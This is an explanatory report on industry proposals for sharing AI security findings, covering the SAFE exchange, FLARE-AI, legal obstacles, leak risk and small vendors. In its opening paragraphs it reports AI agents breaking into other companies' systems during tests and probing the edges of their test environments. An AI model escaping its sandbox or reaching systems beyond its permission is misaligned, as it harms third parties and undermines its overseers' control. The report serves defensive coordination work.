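*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a proposed channel for incidents in which an AI agent breaks into another company's systems during a test. Jailbreak forms and software clearinghouses do not suit such incidents. More than 120 organisations in NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for the channel, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got into Hugging Face.

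Under the draft, companies would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, and affected organisations would hear about them promptly. Participants would then review the whole system together, including the model, its tools, the monitoring and the people in charge. SAFE could turn the lessons into tests, detection rules and recommended settings that anyone could use. The draft also calls for independent governance so that no single vendor controls the findings.

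Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable part. If an agent probes the edge of its test environment and fails to get out, the company running the test has no victim to notify and little reason to publish. Another company with a similar environment could still use the details to check its own.

However, SAFE could share only what companies notice. Anthropic learned of its own models' break-ins only by searching its records, so a confidential exchange alone would not have revealed them. But such an exchange might have let OpenAI warn other companies before its public disclosure, which could have prompted Anthropic to search sooner.

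Participation will also take more courage than in some other schemes, because a company that reports a near miss may have to admit that its own staff configured a test badly. A vendor that forwards a jailbreak found by an outsider admits only that its model has a weakness, which people already assume. The August announcement was an invitation to develop the proposal further, so there were no results to assess.

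### Competition and legal risk

Reports from outsiders avoid part of the competition problem. If the finder sends a flaw to every vendor through FLARE-AI or CERT/CC, no vendor has to decide whether to help its rivals. The Forum's members instead rely on mutual benefit and restrictions on use. That may work for six companies that all have something to offer, but a small vendor that mostly receives warnings is a less attractive partner.

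Even companies that want to share can be unsure what the law allows. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that the three companies were unsure how much it allowed them to tell each other. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, asked for clearer guidance on this and on export controls, which could matter if a recipient is a Chinese vendor such as DeepSeek. Meserole also wanted clarity about when the government might have to publish information that companies give it voluntarily.

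In the US, the main law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It shields them from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory action. Mondaq recommends starting with this law when considering Gold Eagle, but the protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. A company cannot rely on them for a long-term programme if they may lapse every few years. They may also not cover some AI flaws. Although a prompt that steals emails is plainly a cyber threat, one that gets a chatbot to describe how to make drugs may not be.

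The Forum also wants voluntary sharing kept separate from mandatory incident reports. It is concerned that if telling other companies about a near miss automatically created a duty to report it to a regulator, many companies would tell nobody. Separation is reasonable for minor problems, but a strict version could let companies discuss a serious failure among themselves without telling the public. That risk depends largely on how serious an incident must be before the law requires a report, and the companies have an interest in setting that threshold high.

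### Leaks from a shared store

A clearinghouse full of unfixed vulnerabilities would be very useful to an attacker. Fordham expects state-backed hackers to try to break into Gold Eagle's database. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch that the government had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. In November, FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, disclosed unauthorised access to a limited part of its systems, according to IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026). Nobody has publicly connected that incident with Gold Eagle, but the Treasury helps run the clearinghouse.

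The amount an intruder could steal depends on how quickly vendors make repairs. Once the flow of reports is steady,

unfixed flaws in the store = new reports a month × average months to fix

With 1,000 valid reports a month and an average repair time of four months, the store holds details of 4,000 unfixed flaws. Halving the repair time would halve that number. A shortage of maintainers slows repairs, which makes the store more dangerous as well as less useful.

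FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not keeping reports centrally. The finder controls where each one goes, so a break-in at FLARE-AI would not yield a complete collection. Copies still accumulate at the organisations that receive them, including CERT/CC. Each extra recipient is also another possible source of a leak. If every recipient has the same independent chance p of leaking a report during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is

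1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, the chance of a leak is about 15% for eight recipients and 45% for thirty. That is a good reason not to send every report to everyone, but a weaker reason to tell only one vendor. If attackers already have a 10% chance of knowing the flaw, telling eight vendors instead of one would roughly double the chance that they know, even if every leak happened on the first day. In the worked example of eight products, that chance would have to rise more than 3.6-fold before telling only one vendor did less harm.

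A vendor needs a working prompt to test its product for a reported flaw, but a public database can record the type of flaw and the affected systems without the prompt. FLARE-AI is designed to give vendors the full technical report and incident databases only the public information.

### Vendors outside the circle

Small vendors are the hardest to include. Many AI vendors have no reporting channel, so FLARE-AI may have nowhere suitable to send a report. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that large companies can more easily build software to process FLARE-AI reports. The Forum plans a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of frontier models. That would do little to help a firm that runs an open model on its own servers.

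Some small vendors benefit from a fix without receiving any report of the flaw. If a firm's chatbot runs on OpenAI's model and OpenAI trains the model to resist a jailbreak, the firm's customers may get the protection automatically. They won't get it if OpenAI only adds a filter to its own ChatGPT website. A vendor that fixes a shared flaw could therefore tell its business customers which part of the system it changed, so they know whether to add their own filter.

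SAFE's proposed tests and detection rules would be more useful to small vendors because they would be public. A developer with no security researchers could run a ready-made test without joining a confidential group or reconstructing an attack from a description. The exchange would need to keep its tests current. Attackers could also study them, so public tests are better suited to flaws that the larger vendors have already fixed than to flaws still under embargo.

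Until such tests exist, a small vendor mostly has to rely on public notices. A company that built its own chatbot on an open model would probably have learned of Inception from CERT/CC's note on 25 April 2025, the same day as any attacker who read it. By then, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already had 50 days to prepare.
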